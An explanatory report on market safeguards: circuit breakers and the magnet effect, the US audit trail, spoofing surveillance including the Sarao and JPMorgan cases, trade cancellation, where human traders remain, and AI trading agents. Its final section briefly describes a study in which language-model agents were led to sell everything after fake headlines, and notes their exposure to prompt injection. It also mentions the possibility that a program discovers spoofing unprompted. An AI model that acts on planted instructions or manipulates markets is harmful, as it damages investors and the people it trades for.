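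Critics told Lee that a five-minute pause is unlikely to change investors' minds, and that the orders that build up during it arrive all at once afterwards. Others said the market had overheated and had to fall anyway. Most sidecars did not lead to a full halt, since there were 81 sidecars by late September and only ten circuit breakers by early November. These totals don't show that the sidecar worked, though, because some sidecars stopped buying rather than selling, and many falls might have ended anyway.

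The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988 and scrapped it in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with how trading sets prices. Today it would also miss most algorithmic trading, because it applies to trades in baskets of shares and many programs, such as a market maker's, update quotes in one share at a time. US market-wide halts remain rare. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that a sell-off in AI companies' shares lowered the S&P 500 by 3.7% on 20 November 2026. That fall came in the index's worst week for more than 18 months, but it was just over halfway to the first trigger for a halt.

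### Does the threat of a halt speed up selling?

The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders who see a halt coming will sell early to avoid being trapped, and their sales will trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. For example, if selling immediately costs an investor an extra 0.2% and being caught in a halt would cost 3%, selling first is worthwhile when the chance of a halt is above about 7%. Each investor who sells raises that chance for the others.

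Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing worked out a more complete version in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Borrowers can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell as the trigger approaches, and the price comes to reflect the pessimists' opinion. The circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance of a halt, even though nobody in the model panics.

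Evidence from actual markets is mixed. Much of it comes from price limits, which prevent a share from trading more than a set distance from its previous close. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work that found a magnet effect in Korean shares and in 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000. In US Treasury bond futures, however, prices near the limit tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that limits calmed trading in China, where the market-wide breaker had failed in 2016.

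The best evidence on short halts in modern markets comes from *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018). It examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two major European venues and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices approached the trigger. Programs that expect an interruption may withdraw. Some European exchanges also did not publish their exact trigger ranges at the time, which made it hard for traders to rush to trade before a halt.

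Evidence from March 2020 on the magnet effect is mixed. The MIT Golub Center observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared 7%, while the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trades just before the halts. Faster falls would be expected even without a magnet effect, because the sample includes only days when prices fell all the way to the trigger and leaves out days when the selling stopped at 6%.

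The magnet effect is therefore probably weak for brief interruptions in single shares, where a seller who can't trade has to wait only a few minutes. It is more plausible when a halt would last until the next day, as in China. There have been too few market-wide halts to measure the effect well.

### Markets that stay open

A halt works badly if traders can move to a related market that is still open. Korea's sidecar stops programme selling of shares for five minutes, but investors can still sell index futures. This lowers the futures price, which can lead to programme selling of shares when the halt ends. US exchanges avoid this during the day by halting shares, options and index futures together.

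Markets don't coordinate their halts outside regular hours the way they do during them, as *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, points out. Optiver thinks the March 2020 halts worked well but wants the same rules to apply before the opening. At night, US index futures can't trade below a set limit. If that limit is 7% below the close and news makes the index worth 10% less, the futures price will stick at 7% down while a fund that follows the same index falls further. Arbitrageurs can't close the gap, because they can't trade the future below its limit.

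The price bands also apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Some US exchanges open at 4:00 a.m., so shares can trade for five and a half hours each morning without them. Order books are usually thin then, and fewer staff are at work. If exchanges move towards round-the-clock trading without extending these rules, a program could do the most damage when people are least likely to notice.

Cryptocurrency exchanges already trade day and night, and no common rule halts them together. If one exchange stops during a crash, selling moves to the exchanges that remain open. Many of these exchanges let customers borrow, and a program sells a customer's holdings as soon as the collateral runs short. The borrower may be asleep, and there is no 15-minute pause in which a broker might call to ask for more collateral.

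## Records, surveillance and penalties after the trade

Limits and halts can't stop a bad order that has already traded, but regulators can still use records to work out who sent it and why, punish whoever was responsible, and in extreme cases cancel the trade.

After regulators were slow to reconstruct the 2010 Flash Crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA in 2012 to build a single database of orders in shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC in July 2024 that it was fully working. The CAT does not cover futures, so it would not record the E-mini futures orders in which the Flash Crash began.

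### What the audit trail records

One of the hundred child orders from the first section, to buy 100 shares at $50.00, produces several reports. The broker reports receiving the parent order, creating the child order and sending it to an exchange. The exchange reports receiving it and, later, filling it. If the broker's algorithm changes or cancels the order, there are more reports. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), each report carries an identifier, which the CAT's computers use to link the reports into one history of the order. Because the broker and the exchange both report the handover, regulators can compare their versions.

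The CAT also assigns each customer an identifier, so an investigator can follow one customer across several brokers and exchanges. But it records only what happened to an order, not why a program sent it. To find out why, an investigator needs the firm's source code, the program's settings and the staff's messages.

The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 was based on 58 billion a day. Options account for much of the growth. Option quotes rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. Reading one day's events within a single trading day, at ten seconds per event, would take about 260 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States.

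Only authorised staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may query the Consolidated Audit Trail database, and only for regulatory work. Brokers have until the next morning to report a day's events, so it can't help anyone stop a faulty program while the program is running.

### Clocks, and Europe's separate records

US brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for orders that people handle manually. Two brokers' clocks can therefore be 100 milliseconds apart without breaking the rule. Nanex's theory of the Flash Crash relied on a gap of about 25 milliseconds between two bursts of selling. Investigators with only brokers' timestamps might not be able to tell which burst came first. Exchanges' clocks are much more accurate, but they don't show when a broker's computer made its decision.

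The EU requires more accurate clocks but has no central database of orders.

| | United States (CAT) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Where regulators find orders | One database for shares and options | Records at each firm and trading venue, on request |
| What they receive routinely | Order events and trades | Completed trades, by the end of the next working day |
| Clock limit for a high-frequency firm | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
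| Clock limit for manual orders | 1 second | 1 second |
| How long the records last | 3 years in the CAT | At least 5 years |
| Who was behind a trade | A customer code without a name | The client, and the person or algorithm that made the decision |

A European high-frequency firm's clock has to be 500 times as accurate as a US broker's. The EU's trade reports also identify the algorithm, which lets a regulator trace a suspicious trade to a program that someone at the firm approved. But most suspicious orders never result in a trade, and a European regulator who wants to study them has to request and combine records from every venue involved. The American design is better for investigating manipulation across several markets, while the European clocks are better for working out the order of events within a few milliseconds.

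### Who pays for the CAT, and who controls it

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Since then, the exchanges and the SEC have cut processing and storage, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

Some of these savings reduce what investigators can find. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the CAT to delete data older than three years, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). Cases often take longer than that. US authorities charged one trader almost five years after the Flash Crash for his conduct that day. By then, a central database with a three-year limit would no longer have held that day's orders, and investigators would have depended on any records the exchange or brokers still had.

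Privacy has been just as contentious. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC ended the collection of social security numbers in 2020. It ended the collection of Americans' names, addresses and birth years in 2025, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Investigators who find a suspicious pattern now have to ask brokers who was trading. Most such requests go through an older system called the electronic blue sheets, which includes names but covers only completed trades, so it leaves out the cancelled orders that the CAT records.

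The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), with one vote for each exchange. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. Brokers have no vote, though they pay two-thirds of the cost under the current funding plan. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier funding plan in July 2025, and the current one lets the CAT bill brokers only until the end of March 2028.

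On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database and paying for it with money that Congress approves each year. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the main brokers' association had already backed public funding. The proposal has not taken effect, and comments are due by 25 January 2027. Investors would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on trades, which brokers pass on. The larger change would be that Congress decides how much to spend. It could restrain costs, but it could also weaken surveillance by cutting the budget. Nasdaq and Cboe also want the exchanges to have equal access to the data, which matters because exchanges do much of the routine searching for manipulation.

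### Orders that nobody means to fill

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a trader sells 500 E-mini contracts, then places five more sell orders for 600 contracts each, slightly above the current price. The order book now shows 3,000 more contracts for sale. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign that the price is about to fall, and lower their bids and offers. If the price drops by one index point, worth $50 per contract, the trader buys back the 500 contracts for a profit of $25,000 and cancels the five large orders.

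Each of those orders looks ordinary on its own. A person approving it beforehand would see a sell order at a sensible price, and it might pass every automatic check. Frequent cancellation is also weak evidence of wrongdoing, since honest market makers cancel whenever prices move. The US ban on spoofing in futures, which Congress passed in 2010, depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it.

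### From an alert to a case

Suppose a broker's customers send 10 million orders in a day, an invented figure. Overnight, surveillance software narrows these to a smaller set by searching for large orders on one side of the book that disappear soon after the same customer trades on the other side.

| Stage | How many remain | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10,000,000 | – |
| Matches with the pattern | 1,000 | Software |
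| Alerts, after removing small orders and grouping repeats | 120 | Software |
| Investigations | 6 | Analysts |
| Reports to the regulator | 1 | Compliance officer |

During triage, an analyst spends perhaps 15 minutes on each alert, looking at the order book just before and after the cancellation. The cancellation often has an innocent explanation, such as a jump in the index future that made the large order's price out of date. The 120 alerts take 30 hours, or a day's work for about four analysts. If each alert involves 50 orders, the analysts look at 6,000 orders, or 0.06% of the day's total.

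For the six that remain, an investigator collects months of the customer's orders. A customer may quickly cancel one order after a change of mind, but that explanation is much less plausible if they cancel their large orders every time the small one trades. The investigator also reads messages and listens to recorded calls. If the investigator still suspects the customer, the firm reports it to the regulator, which can compare the customer's trading at other brokers and demand documents.

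EU rules require an appropriate level of human analysis in this process, but the FCA's 2025 review found that some firms had few staff handling many alerts. If our broker had two analysts instead of four, they would have only seven and a half minutes for each alert. The firm could reduce alerts by raising the software's thresholds, but its analysts would then miss some real spoofing. A customer who guesses that the software searches for cancellations within five seconds can also avoid an alert by waiting six seconds to cancel.

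### Navinder Sarao's five years

Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) alleged that his program usually placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. It alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015 and cancelled nearly all of these orders before they traded. The CFTC also said that on the day of the Flash Crash, the program ran for more than two hours before prices collapsed.

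The exchange's records contained these orders. Kirilenko and colleagues could link every E-mini trade that week to an account, but cancelled orders don't result in trades, so they could not be found this way. The regulators' joint report of September 2010 didn't mention Sarao, and he carried on. US prosecutors filed a sealed criminal complaint on 11 February 2015, and the CFTC sued on 17 April. Both cases became public when British police arrested him on 21 April, according to the National Law Review.

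In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to more than $38 million in sanctions and a permanent trading ban, the CFTC announced. The final civil order found that he had tried to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times and succeeded on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash (CFTC). This finding is much narrower than the claim that he caused the crash. Eight of the 12 days came after the crash, so faster detection could have prevented the manipulation on those days.

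The evidence of Sarao's intent included e-mails in which he asked for software that would cancel an order if the market price came close to it. Although a program has no intentions of its own, its owner's instructions can show a court what the owner intended. Such evidence would be less useful if a machine-learning program had discovered spoofing as a way to make money without anyone asking for it.

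### JPMorgan, before and after the $920 million settlement

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million, a record for spoofing, over its traders' conduct in precious-metals and US government bond futures between 2008 and 2016. People, rather than an algorithm, placed the deceptive orders. The CFTC found that the bank had failed to stop the spoofing despite warnings that included alerts from its own surveillance software, questions from the exchange and a complaint by one of its traders. Staff had not followed up the alerts properly.

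As part of the 2020 settlement, JPMorgan pointed to improvements in its surveillance. But the CFTC (2024) found that the bank's surveillance system had been missing more than 99% of order messages on one US futures exchange since 2014, amounting to billions of messages. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. JPMorgan said it discovered the gap only in 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, so it could not have told the regulator about it in 2020.

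The bank had not set up some data feeds to deliver every order. It checked other feeds for completeness each quarter, but not those that came directly from exchanges, because staff considered an exchange a "golden source" that needed no testing. The exchange's data may well have been accurate, but most of it was not reaching the bank's system.

A surveillance system that receives no orders produces no alerts, so traders appear to be behaving well. Comparing message counts could have exposed the problem. If an exchange records 10 million messages from a bank's customers and the bank's surveillance system holds fewer than 100,000, even someone who doesn't understand spoofing can see that data is missing. Knight had no similar check to compare the orders entering its router with those leaving it. A bank can also test the whole system by planting a fake spoofing pattern in the data and checking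 whether an analyst receives an alert.

Three US regulators penalised JPMorgan in 2024.

| Regulator | Penalty | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $250 million | Billions of instances of trading unmonitored on at least 30 venues |
| Federal Reserve | $98.2 million | Inadequate monitoring from 2014 to 2023 |
| CFTC | $200 million | Billions of order messages unmonitored from 2014 to 2021 |

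The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), a bank supervisor, also required JPMorgan to get its agreement before adding trading venues. The CFTC let JPMorgan offset up to $100 million of its penalty with payments to the other two regulators, so the total was at least $448.2 million. CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (2024) that the improvements promised in 2020 had failed. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reported that JPMorgan had told the CFTC it closed the gaps by 2023, and that the OCC lifted its order in March 2026 without giving a reason.

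The announcements don't say whether any of the unmonitored orders were manipulative. The futures exchange's own surveillance provided some oversight, but an exchange sees only its own market. The bank was supposed to notice if a customer manipulated prices in one market to profit in another.

### Cancelling a trade

A US exchange can cancel a trade as clearly erroneous, which undoes the harm to an investor who got the wrong price, as a fine does not. The exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the error. Under the rules that followed the Flash Crash, a trade during regular hours had to differ from the reference price by at least 10% for a share priced up to $25, 5% for one priced above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for a more expensive one. If the error affected 20 or more securities, the threshold was 30% for all of them.

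A broker normally has to ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. An official at the exchange then decides, usually within another 30 minutes, and the losing side can appeal. This is one of the few times a person still examines individual trades, though the thresholds leave little discretion.

On 6 May 2010 the exchanges had no fixed threshold for cancelling trades in a market-wide event. After the close, they agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. If a share had been trading at $40 at that time, an investor who sold at $15 got her shares back, but one who sold at $17 did not. If a trader had bought 1,000 shares at $15 and quickly resold them at $20, the exchange cancelled his purchase but let his sale stand. He then owed 1,000 shares that would cost about $20,000 more to buy back than he had sold them for. The regulators' joint report found that uncertainty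 about which trades would survive could make traders less willing to buy in a crash.

The 30% threshold was in force by 1 August 2012, when Knight's router traded in 154 stocks. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of them, so almost all of Knight's trades stood. That was harsh on Knight but fair to its counterparties, many of whom had already used the money or hedged their new positions. If a firm could undo any trade it regretted, its counterparties could not rely on their trades with it.

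Cancellation now matters more early in the morning and in the evening, when the price bands don't apply.

### What penalties can deter

Penalties work best against people who choose to break a rule and expect to be caught. If a spoofer stands to make $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed $10 million to make spoofing unprofitable on average. Sarao's sanctions came to slightly less than the $40 million the CFTC said he had made from all his E-mini trading, so the money alone would hardly deter someone who expected to get away with it. The trading ban and the risk of prison probably matter more, although the judge sentenced Sarao, who had cooperated with prosecutors, to a year of home detention. Nobody can measure deterrence well, because a fall in detected spoofing could mean traders have stopped or have become better at hiding it.

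Fines do much less to prevent accidents. No one at Knight or Citigroup chose to send the faulty orders, and Knight's trading loss was far larger than its penalty. A fine can still make firms maintain controls they would otherwise neglect, particularly where most of the harm falls on others. JPMorgan lost nothing directly from its missing surveillance data until regulators penalised it.

Cancellation also comes late. In May 2010, investors spent an afternoon not knowing what they owned before the exchanges cancelled the penny trades. Records can still prevent later accidents if people use them to change the automatic controls, as the exchanges did when they adopted price bands.

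## Where human traders still decide individual trades

In some markets, a person still considers each trade before it happens, often for several minutes and sometimes for days. These include the markets for large blocks of shares, corporate bonds that seldom trade, derivatives written for one customer, and complicated packages of options, as well as the opening and closing auctions of the New York Stock Exchange. People mostly make these decisions themselves with help from software, rather than approving a computer's decision.

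As with currencies, most published figures for these markets count electronic trading, which includes people clicking on prices.

### Two ways to sell a bond

Suppose a fund wants to sell $10 million of a company's bonds due in 2034. The company has 20 bonds, and this one last traded three days ago, so the fund's trader has no current price to look up. She estimates one from recent trades in the company's other bonds, then telephones two dealers she knows well. One bids $99.40 per $100 of bonds. When she mentions that a competitor might do better, the dealer raises the bid to $99.50, which brings the fund an extra $10,000, and they agree.

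She could have asked ten dealers, but then nine losing bidders would know that somebody was selling a large quantity. They might sell their own holdings first, and the winner, expecting this, would bid less. If that lowered the bid by 25 cents, the fund would get $25,000 less.

On a sale of $200,000, the same 25 cents per $100 would cost only $500. For a trade that size, the trader sends many dealers an electronic request for quotes. The dealers' programs return prices, and she or her software takes the best one.

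Blocks of $5 million or more make up about 45% of trading in US investment-grade bonds but only about 2% of the trades, according to MarketAxess' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The average block is about 40 times as large as the average smaller trade. MarketAxess, which runs a bond-trading platform and wants to win these trades, said that traders still arranged most blocks by telephone or chat. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports a Barclays estimate that about 35% of blocks now go through electronic requests or portfolio trades, in which a dealer prices a whole list of bonds together. That share was 7% a little less than a decade ago.

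In June 2026, electronic trades of all sizes made up 53% of volume in investment-grade bonds and 34% in high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue (The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026)). The investment-grade share was only 8% in 2013, according to an item in Coalition Greenwich's *In the news*, and has grown unevenly since. The DESK's *E-trading flat as US credit volumes balloon* reported that it hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

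### Share blocks, option packages and private contracts

A pension fund wants to sell 2 million shares of a company at about $50 each, and about 4 million of the company's shares trade each day. An execution algorithm that keeps to 10% of the volume would need five days, during which the price could fall or other traders could notice the selling. The fund can instead telephone a bank, which might offer $49.25 a share for the whole block. The fund would receive about $1.5 million less than at the current price, but it would know the price for all its shares before selling any.

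If the price falls to $48 before the bank can resell, the bank loses $2.5 million. Its trader therefore wants to know why the fund is selling and whether it plans to sell more. A fund that says it has no more to sell, then sells another 2 million shares the next day, can expect worse offers in future.

Automatic execution is spreading to larger orders where prices are easier to work out. A dealer can value an exchange-traded fund, for example, from the shares the fund holds. On the Tradeweb platform, automated trades of more than 100,000 shares in these funds rose by 95% from 2024 to 2025, according to Markets Media's *Automated ETF execution grows at Tradeweb*. The growth rate doesn't show how many large orders people still handle.

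Options traders often want several options as a package, so that a gain on one limits the loss on another. A share with 1,000 listed options has about 41 billion possible packages of four, and no market maker can keep prices posted for all of them. On an exchange floor, a broker describes the package to a group of market makers, who call out prices and may haggle over the quantity. A program could also price a package on request, as programs already do for bonds. In May 2020 Ed Tilly, then head of the options exchange Cboe, said that customers rather than management would decide when its floor was no longer useful (Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*).

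Bespoke derivatives take the longest to arrange. Suppose an airline has a variable-rate loan that it will repay on irregular dates, and it may sell two of its aircraft early. It asks a bank to swap its variable payments for fixed ones on the same dates, with a right to cancel if it sells the aircraft. A program can value that contract once it has the terms, but people have to agree on the terms, including the collateral, and judge whether the airline will still be able to pay in nine years. The share of these contracts traded electronically would mean little, because most of the work comes before anyone quotes a price.

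### Opening and closing at the NYSE

The NYSE's designated market makers do most of their trading by algorithm, but they can run an opening or closing auction by hand. Suppose a company announces a large loss overnight, and at $45 there are orders to sell 500,000 shares and to buy 300,000. The market maker can delay the opening, publish a likely price range to attract buyers, and buy some of the remaining 200,000 shares for its own account. It has to judge how long to wait and how many shares to risk holding.

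Floor brokers, who act for clients, matter most at the close. The NYSE puts its closing auction at $18.9 billion a day, about 7% of the volume in its listed shares. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) describes the privileges that brokers had there. An ordinary order for the auction had to arrive by 3:50 p.m., and the sender could not then change it. A broker using a "D Order" could enter, change or cancel it until ten seconds before 4:00. Until 3:55, the exchange also left D Orders out of the totals it published, so other investors didn't know how many shares people really wanted to buy and sell.

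D Orders made up about a third of the auction's volume, and Hu and Murphy estimate that the NYSE earned between $52 million and $101 million from them in 2018. The volume is poor evidence that clients value the brokers' judgement, since many may have just wanted the extra ten minutes. A program could wait until 3:59 as easily as a broker if the rules allowed it.

### Spring 2020, when the floor closed

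On 23 March 2020 the NYSE closed its floor because of the pandemic, and trading continued electronically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), designated market makers kept working remotely, but floor brokers could not execute trades. The floor partly reopened on 26 May. The number of floor brokers had already fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred, and about 80% of the exchange's volume was electronic just before the closure.

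Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor contributed. Because the pandemic was disrupting every market, they matched NYSE shares with similar ones on Nasdaq, which has no floor, and compared the changes. Suppose the average spread rose from 10 cents to 16 on the NYSE and from 10 cents to 14 on Nasdaq. The researchers would attribute four cents of the NYSE increase to the pandemic and the other two to the loss of the floor.

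Spreads widened more on the NYSE. Pricing errors, which are brief departures from a share's underlying value, increased by 2–6% (University at Buffalo, *Not so fast, robots*, 2023). In the 2020 working paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the effects were largest around the opening and closing auctions, where trading is least routine. To find out why, the researchers studied two different partial reopenings. They concluded that people who meet in person share valuable information that algorithms lack.

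Hu and Murphy reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the closing auction. While the floor was shut, the share of final volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the price the exchange indicated at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31%. Nasdaq's auctions showed no such change, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared once the floor reopened.

Part of this result was inevitable, because with no D Orders to leave out, the totals at 3:55 were bound to be more complete. The closure shows that the brokers' privileges had kept information from other investors, but a more accurate forecast at 3:55 doesn't prove that the price at 4:00 was better. To assess closing prices, Hu and Murphy relied on data from 2011 to 2018. About two-thirds of the NYSE's closing price deviations reversed by the next morning, compared with a third on Nasdaq, which suggests that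 NYSE closing prices were less accurate. The later published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also found more reversals on the NYSE. But *Closing auctions* (Jegadeesh and Wu, 2022) found that the NYSE's auctions offered more depth, so they could absorb larger orders.

The case for the floor is stronger for the rest of the day. Some doubt remains because the closure came during a crash, and the pandemic may have hurt NYSE companies more than their Nasdaq matches. The two reopenings reduce that doubt, since another explanation would have to fit their dates as well. The NYSE's own study also found wider spreads during the closure, though the exchange had an obvious interest in the result.

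Floor traders probably made trading slightly better during the day, but their privileges at the close may have cost other investors as much as they were worth. Neither study measured trading without any human judgement, because the market makers' staff were still working.

### Which reasons depend on judgement

| Why a person remains | Example | Does it depend on human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparable prices | A bond that last traded three days ago | Partly, but programs now estimate many of these prices |
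| Size would reveal the trader's intention | A $10 million bond sale | Partly. Choosing whom to ask takes judgement, but software can also hide an order |
| Terms to negotiate | The airline's swap | Yes |
| Relationships and trust | The bank that buys 2 million shares | Mostly |
| Large loss per decision | Any block | No. It makes a person's time worth paying for |
| Rules or fees | D Orders at the NYSE | No |

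Missing prices matter less than they used to. The share of US investment-grade bonds that go a week without trading fell from 30% in 2016 to 10% in 2025, according to OECD figures in EconoTimes' *EU and UK Corporate Bond Trading Broadened as U.S. Investment-Grade Inactivity Fell* (2026). Prices for US government bonds are much easier to find, yet only 61% of trading in them was electronic in October 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge*). Something other than missing prices must keep people involved in the other 39%, most likely trade size and relationships.

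Judging which clients to trust may also depend less on human traders than it seems. A bank can measure how far the price moved after each client's past trades, and a program could use that record to offer worse prices to clients who had hidden the true size of their sales. The program would work poorly for a new client, or for a familiar one who had an unusual reason to sell.

### Sending only the exceptions to people

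Many funds now let software handle ordinary bond trades and send the rest to a trader. Suppose a fund's software may accept a dealer's price only if all of these invented conditions hold:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The trade is under $1 million | A trader decides whom to ask |
| At least three dealers answer | A trader telephones others |
| The best price is within 0.2% of the fund's estimate | A trader checks the estimate and the news |
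| The issuer has made no announcement today | A trader decides whether to wait |

Dealers are automating too. On MarketAxess, their algorithms supply 88% of the responses to price requests for investment-grade bonds, so in many small trades programs generate both the request and the response.

In late 2023 one very large investment manager on that platform automated 54% of its trades, which made up 14% of its volume. By late 2025 it automated 82% of its trades, which made up 35% of its volume. If that manager made 500 trades a day and had ten traders, each trader would have handled 23 trades in an eight-hour day in late 2023, at about 21 minutes per trade. By late 2025 each would have handled nine, at about 53 minutes per trade.

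Traders could lose that extra time on a bad day. If prices moved so sharply that 40% of the trades failed a condition, each trader would have to deal with 20 trades instead of nine, and each trade would need more thought.

Conditions on single trades also miss a large sale that someone has split up. Twenty sales of $500,000 in the same bond would each pass the size limit, though together they are worth $10 million. The software has to add them up, as a broker's credit check adds up open orders.

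Agreement on a price can also mislead, because three programs using the same outdated data provide little more evidence than one. If good news about a company has not yet reached the data that the fund and the dealers use, three dealers' programs may all bid close to the fund's estimate, and the software would then sell for too little.

### How much further automation should go

The volume of small trades is the best argument for automating them. The number of investment-grade bond trades under $5 million has almost tripled since 2021, according to MarketAxess. The company, which sells automation tools, also says that dealers' algorithms have narrowed spreads and answered more requests for quotes, even on block trades. People make expensive mistakes too, as a Citigroup trader did with a $444 billion basket.

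Automated pricing is riskier for large trades. A program that misprices a bond by 1% loses $2,000 on a $200,000 trade but $200,000 on a $20 million one. Until someone notices, it may also repeat the error for every client who asks for a price, while a dealer who has just lost $200,000 will probably stop and think.

Traders doubt that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, will replace them soon. In November 2026 they told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that agents might go rogue and that human relationships are valuable. The traders have a stake in this view, but their point about relationships fits the way people trade blocks. Alex Svanevik, head of the cryptocurrency data firm Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028 (Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*).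 He was comparing agents with people who click buttons on a screen, so he and the traders could both be right.

Progress in bonds may be slow for the more ordinary reason that few professionals use an execution management system for them, the software from which a trader sends and tracks orders. Lai (2026) reported in *Execution management systems still in early stages of adoption in fixed income* that only about 29% of professionals at large investment firms, and 15% across the market, use one for bonds. Despite fears of job cuts, the average number of corporate bond traders per desk also rose over the year covered by The DESK's *US credit traders watch volumes, e-trading grow*.

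### Large, rare decisions

Whether a person still makes a trading decision may have more to do with its size and rarity than its difficulty. Forecasting a share's price a second ahead is hard, but programs do it because each forecast is worth little and there are millions of them. Government bonds are fairly easy to price, yet people still arrange many of the trades in them.

The cost of a trader's time helps explain this. If a trader costs $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, ten minutes of her time costs about $33. If she improves the price by 0.01% in those ten minutes, her work pays for itself on trades above about $330,000. The average US corporate bond trade in June 2026 was $448,000, according to The DESK, not far above that threshold. If better software halved her advantage, the threshold would rise to about $670,000, and the average trade would no longer be worth her time.

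Rarity matters because it leaves a firm with few trades over which to spread the cost of building a program and few examples for testing it. Difficulty also has some effect. In the older data on US share-index futures, people handled a much larger share of trades that combined several contracts than of other trades.

Nasdaq's closing auction is an exception to this pattern. It is fully electronic, even though it also happens once a day and is about as large as the NYSE's, at $16 million to $18 million for a typical large company in Hu and Murphy's data. The NYSE's rules, rather than the size or rarity of the auctions, can explain why it uses floor brokers and Nasdaq doesn't.

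The auction differs from a block trade in more than size and rarity. Thousands of investors each choose their own price and quantity, and the computer only has to find the price at which the most shares can trade. Nobody has to buy the whole amount or guess why somebody else is selling. A human trader is more useful in a block trade, where one firm has to commit a large sum to a trade with a single counterparty who may know more than it does.

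A change in how a market is organised can remove the need for a human trader, even if programs get no better at judging trades. In late 2025 MarketAxess announced a closing auction for the most heavily traded bonds. If enough investors use it, a fund with $10 million of these bonds to sell could enter an order at the end of the day instead of telephoning two dealers.

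## AI agents as traders under the existing controls

Most AI agents at trading firms do not yet trade and mainly do lower-risk work such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. She warned that this could change quickly.

In October 2026 the Bank and the FCA published a survey of AI agents in financial services. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents who completed the survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey was not limited to trading, so many of these agents probably never handle orders.

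Small investors may have gone further. Some brokers now let customers connect an agent that places and cancels orders for them. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how much they trade.

### How an agent differs from a fixed algorithm

The execution algorithm in the first section splits a purchase of 10,000 shares by rules that its developers wrote. An agent built on a language model, a program trained to write using huge amounts of text, has no such rules. If an investor tells one to "sell some shares if the news gets worse", what counts as worse and how much to sell depend on the model. Its output is also partly random, so with identical prices and news the agent might sell 300 shares in one run and none in the next. According to Lopez-Lira's *Can Large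 Language Models Trade?*, trading by language model differs from classic algorithms in having no clear rules and no objective function, the formula that defines a program's goal.

An agent's behaviour can change without anyone at the firm releasing new code. Many firms will rent a language model from an outside company, and if that company replaces the model, the same instructions may produce different trades. An agent that keeps notes on its past trades also changes as the notes accumulate.

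Agents respond to text as well as prices, so outsiders can use text to influence them. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a shareholding and showed them false news. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same when shown the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. People fell for that release too, but agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to them in a web page or message.

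### Order limits and what they cost

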